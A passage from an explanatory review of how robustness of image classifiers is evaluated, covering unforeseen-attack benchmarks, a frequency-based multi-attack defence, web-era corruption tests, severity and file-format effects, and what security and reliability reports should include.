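| Vision transformer, L-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
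| ResNet-50, L-infinity training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% | 15.4% |

Large modern networks can do fairly well on UA2 with little or no Lp robustness. Adversarial training also helps, and Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because it raised ResNet-50's score to 13.9 per cent, against 10.0 for L-infinity training. JPEG, an attack that changes the cosine coefficients of small image blocks, accounts for all of that gap. The average score on the other seven attacks is about 10.2 per cent for L2 training and 10.4 for L-infinity.

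The order of the top two models is just as fragile. DINOv2 leads the adversarially trained transformer by 1.9 points, but leaving out Kaleidoscope puts the transformer ahead by about 3 points. The nineteen attacks also include an optimised version of fog, a low-frequency corruption, but the core eight do not. UA2 therefore omits one of the conditions in which adversarial training reduces performance most.

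Kaufmann and colleagues also compared optimised and unoptimised versions of the attacks. Accuracy under the unoptimised versions correlated with accuracy on ImageNet-C, while results under the optimised versions resembled those for Lp attacks. The ranking of classifiers can therefore depend on whether a test measures average or worst-case damage, even when the kind of change is the same.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, adversarial training at 4/255 gave a UA2 score of 37.3 per cent. Adding PixMix, which blends training photographs with other pictures, raised the score to 45.1 per cent and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3 to 91.4 per cent.

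### Mixed attacks and weak attacks

Defences against several kinds of attack are harder to evaluate, because an attack outside the Lp ball may have no standard strength or thoroughly tested implementation. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, June 2026) proposes a frequency-based defence that has this problem. It observes that Lp perturbations have more of their energy at high frequencies, while colour attacks shift hues smoothly across the picture. The defence sorts the training attacks into six groups by spectrum. A small network predicts which group an incoming image belongs to, and the main classifier processes the image with filters specialised for that group.

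The experiments tested the defence on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with all pictures at 32 by 32 pixels, using a ResNet-34 and a small hybrid of convolutional network and transformer. One mixture of attacks included L-infinity, L2 and five colour attacks. Another included the same two Lp attacks, one colour attack, a bending attack, and an attack that stays close to realistic images. The table gives ResNet-34 results on CIFAR-100 for the first mixture. RAMP is a defence designed for several Lp norms, and Mean-AT trains on the average loss over all the attacks.

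| Defence | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | ACE (colour) | ReColorAdv (colour) | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 19.8% | 31.9% |
| Mean-AT | 73.5% | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 16.7% | 25.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 36.7% | 2.9% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

TaFD gives the most balanced protection of the three, but the average overstates its lead over RAMP because five of the seven attacks change colour. Xie and colleagues publish each attack's result separately, so Lp and colour attacks can be weighted equally, which reduces the lead from about 19 points to 11. In the same mixture on Tiny-ImageNet, the ResNet-34 version came third, with 12.2 per cent against 14.1 for the best defence.

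These scores do not measure robustness to unfamiliar attacks, because the defence trained on every type of attack in the mixture. The attacks outside the Lp balls were also weaker than they could have been. Xie and colleagues increased the L-infinity and L2 attacks from 10 steps in training to 100 in the final test but left all the others at their training settings. On Tiny-ImageNet, they reduced the step sizes of the colour attacks to keep the pictures plausible, because these attacks had no explicit limits. Without a limit, robust accuracy does not refer to a defined set of changes, and the score depends on the step size.

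Xie and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how the defence works and tries to mislead both the small network and the classifier. The small network made many more mistakes, but robust accuracy did not fall. This is useful evidence, but it rules out only one strategy. The attacker had to pursue two goals at once, which weakened the search for a wrong answer. A more demanding test would run a separate attack on each of the six routes and count the image as broken if any result fooled the complete system. A gradient-free attack would also help, because the choice of route is a hard switch with no gradient, and the test relied on an approximation.

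### Corruption tests for models trained on web images

It was reasonable to assume that the ImageNet-C corruptions were new to networks trained only on ImageNet, but models such as CLIP learn from web images, many of which are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, and easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. A high ImageNet-C score may therefore show that a model has trained on similar corruptions, not that it can handle new ones.

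Their replacement, LAION-C, applies six artificial distortions to photographs at five strengths. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The others add stickers, cover the object with geometric shapes, imitate a digital glitch, or lighten and darken alternating squares of the image. The test has 16 broad classes with 273 photographs each, and applying every distortion at every strength gives 131,040 images.

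Li, Klein and colleagues give evidence that the LAION-C distortions are less familiar than the ImageNet-C corruptions. They found ImageNet-C look-alikes in the web data, and their models did worse on LAION-C. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is also farther from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40). Worse accuracy is the weakest evidence of the three, since a distortion can lower accuracy just by destroying information.

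To check that enough information remained, they fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 other photographs with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitch | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

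After training on the corruptions, average accuracy on the distorted images rose from about 57 to 88 per cent, while accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8 to 99.2. The distorted images therefore keep much of the information needed to classify them. The result also shows that a corruption test quickly loses its meaning once a model trains on the corruptions in it.

The problem can arise without anyone copying the test set. Li, Klein and colleagues report that Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found some augmentation methods that seemed to improve robustness in general but worked well only because they resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions. In such cases, a low error rate measures how closely the training augmentations match the benchmark. Testers can check for this by listing the transformations used in training and reporting separate results for corruptions unlike any of them.

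LAION-C also compares models with people. In a laboratory, 19 participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of the 16 classes. The best model did about as well as the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and much better on the other three distortions. On the strongest vertical lines, however, the best person beat every model. Models and people often made mistakes on different pictures, so equal accuracy did not mean that they recognised objects in the same way. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a baseline for current models, not an estimate of how well those perform.

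LAION-C does not replace a low-frequency test, because none of its six distortions covers a picture with smooth haze or uniformly lowers its contrast. A model could do well on all six and still perform poorly in fog.

### Severity and file format

Testing at only one severity can rank the wrong model first. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on MNIST digits that were clean or had only faint noise, then tested them on ten increasing noise levels. For each of more than 20 training methods, they averaged the three models that did best at level 4.

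| Training method | Noise of 0.32 (level 4) | Noise of 0.40 (level 5) | Noise of 0.48 (level 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Standard training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |

CAD is slightly ahead at level 4 but more than 10 points behind Mixup at level 6. Averaging over severities or stopping the test at level 4 would hide this reversal. Li, Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 images altered to look like photographs taken in poor light. Larger networks reduced the differences but did not remove them.

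The way a test set is stored can affect accuracy more than the severity of the corruption does. Ford and colleagues tested their noise-trained ImageNet network on the heaviest level of Gaussian noise. It was 57 per cent accurate when they added the noise in memory, but 10 per cent accurate on the published JPEG files of the same corruption. The two versions look almost identical to people.

Averaged over all five severities of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network beat the standard one by 27 points on images kept in memory (67.5 per cent against 40.3) but by less than 4 on JPEG files (40.3 against 36.6). A researcher could therefore conclude that noise training helps a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the images were saved as JPEGs. The in-memory result is relevant to a camera that sends raw pixels to the classifier, and the JPEG result to a service that receives compressed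 uploads.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a team must choose between two classifiers. The numbers in this example are invented. The first row uses the strongest available attack at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The corruption rows use ordinary random damage, and the band rows use stronger random noise of a fixed L2 size, confined to one frequency band at a time.

| Test (invented results) | Classifier A | Classifier B |
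|---|---|---|
| **Robust accuracy** | **50%** | **2%** |
| Noise | 82% | 70% |
| Blur | 80% | 80% |
| Fog | 60% | 92% |
| Low contrast | 58% | 90% |
| **Mean corruption accuracy** | **70%** | **83%** |
| Low-frequency noise | 55% | 88% |
| Middle-frequency noise | 74% | 70% |
| High-frequency noise | 82% | 40% |
| **Worst-band accuracy** | **55%** | **40%** |

A has higher robust accuracy and worst-band accuracy, while B has higher mean corruption accuracy. These results are consistent because B performs very well in fog and low contrast, which make up half of the corruption average, but is very vulnerable to strong high-frequency noise.

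For reliability, the choice depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose that a camera sees only fog and strong high-frequency noise, with noise in a share $q$ of its pictures. A is more accurate when

$$82q+60(1-q)>40q+92(1-q),$$

which is true when $q$ is above 32/74, or about 43 per cent. In a foggy harbour with a good sensor, B is the better choice. With a failing sensor in clearer weather, A could be. An equally weighted corruption average assumes that every condition is equally common, and very few places are like that. Worst-band accuracy assumes nothing about frequency of occurrence, but it can reject a good classifier because of noise that the camera will never produce.

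A security claim needs a different calculation, because an attacker will choose whichever method works on each picture. Suppose that an attacker may either add a small L-infinity perturbation or choose the most damaging fog pattern, and that A keeps 35 per cent accuracy and B 60 per cent against the chosen fog. If a model withstands the two attacks on shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of the images, the share $r$ on which it withstands both satisfies

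$$\max(0,\,r_1+r_2-1)\;\le\; r\;\le\;\min(r_1,r_2).$$

For A, $r$ could be anything from 0 to 35 per cent. For B, it is at most 2 per cent. Averaging each model's two scores would give 42.5 per cent for A and 31 per cent for B, but neither model can reach its average against this attacker. The separate scores show that B is unsafe, but to find out whether A is safe, the team has to run both attacks on every image and count only the images that A classifies correctly under both.

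### What to report for each kind of claim

The example leads to two different reports.

| Part of the report | Security claim | Reliability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, with evidence from people that these changes keep the correct label | where the classifier will work and how often each condition occurs |
| Main score | share of images classified correctly under every permitted attack | average accuracy, weighted by how often each condition occurs |
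| Breakdown | every attack, its settings, and whether training included it | every corruption at every severity, frequency bands and classes |
| Checks | attacks adapted to the defence, gradient-free attacks, and accuracy in random noise as a warning of misleading gradients | training augmentations, file format, and how well confidence matches accuracy |

Security and reliability reports should both give accuracy on unaltered images and the date of the test. A security report that doesn't model a realistic attacker supports only a claim about the chosen Lp ball. In a reliability report, the weights given to each condition matter as much as the accuracy figures. A team that doesn't know how common fog will be can publish the accuracy for each condition and let users apply their own weights.

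A reliability report should use the breakdown by frequency mainly for diagnosis. A weakness in one band can indicate trouble with a new sensor or compression method before anyone has collected examples. The breakdown cannot replace tests with real fog, since the network that Yin and colleagues trained on artificial fog noise became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate in fog. In security testing, a band-limited attack is a useful check when the search for adversarial examples has stalled, because any misclassified image inside the permitted ball is a valid adversarial example, whatever the frequency of its perturbation.

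Some systems need separate reports on natural corruption and deliberate attacks. A road-sign classifier has to classify signs in fog every winter, and it may also have to classify signs that someone has altered with a sticker. Combining the two results in one robustness score could hide a failure in one behind a gain in the other.

### Whether a finite set of tests is enough

No finite list of tests covers every way in which images may change, so a classifier could pass every test in these benchmarks and still fail on another kind of damage. Croce and colleagues accept a version of this, warning that a good RobustBench score does not guarantee safety in use, since Lp attacks and common corruptions may not represent all realistic threats.

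One reply to the objection is that results on tested conditions often predict results on untested ones, and the close fits in *OODRobustBench* support this for many shifts. But prediction works least well for the changes that prompted the objection. The fits were weakest for fog, contrast and noise, and robustness within the Lp balls had almost no relation to robustness against several attacks outside them.

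Another approach is to keep some attacks out of training, as ImageNet-UA does, and treat them as a sample of unknown attacks. This is better, but the sample is small. Across the eight core attacks, DINOv2's lead over the adversarially trained transformer averages 1.9 points, with differences ranging from 38 points in its favour to 38 against. If the eight were a random sample of possible attacks, the standard error of the lead would be about 8 points. Testing more photographs would not reduce it, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of attacks. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since Kaufmann and colleagues chose the eight for variety and effectiveness rather than at random.

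Robustness proofs, such as those from randomised smoothing, cover every perturbation in a set, including ones no tester has thought of, but only if someone can define that set mathematically.

Testing can also continue after a classifier is in use. Because labels for new pictures are expensive, Li, Wang and colleagues found a way to estimate robust accuracy without them. They measured how often pairs of robust models gave the same answer under attack, and compared the rates on ordinary and shifted images. The relation was nearly linear for both the newly gathered CIFAR-10.1 pictures ($R^2=0.99$) and impulse noise ($R^2=0.95$). An operator could track this agreement to notice when conditions have changed and decide when to pay for labels. Like other predictions from past trends, the estimate may be wrong for a shift unlike those two.

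The objection still holds, though these replies limit what follows from it. A finite set of tests cannot show that a classifier is robust in general, but it can support the claim that the classifier is robust under named conditions or against a named attacker. A single failure within that scope refutes the claim. Testers can use each new failure to test later models, as long as they also keep finding failures that those models have not trained on.
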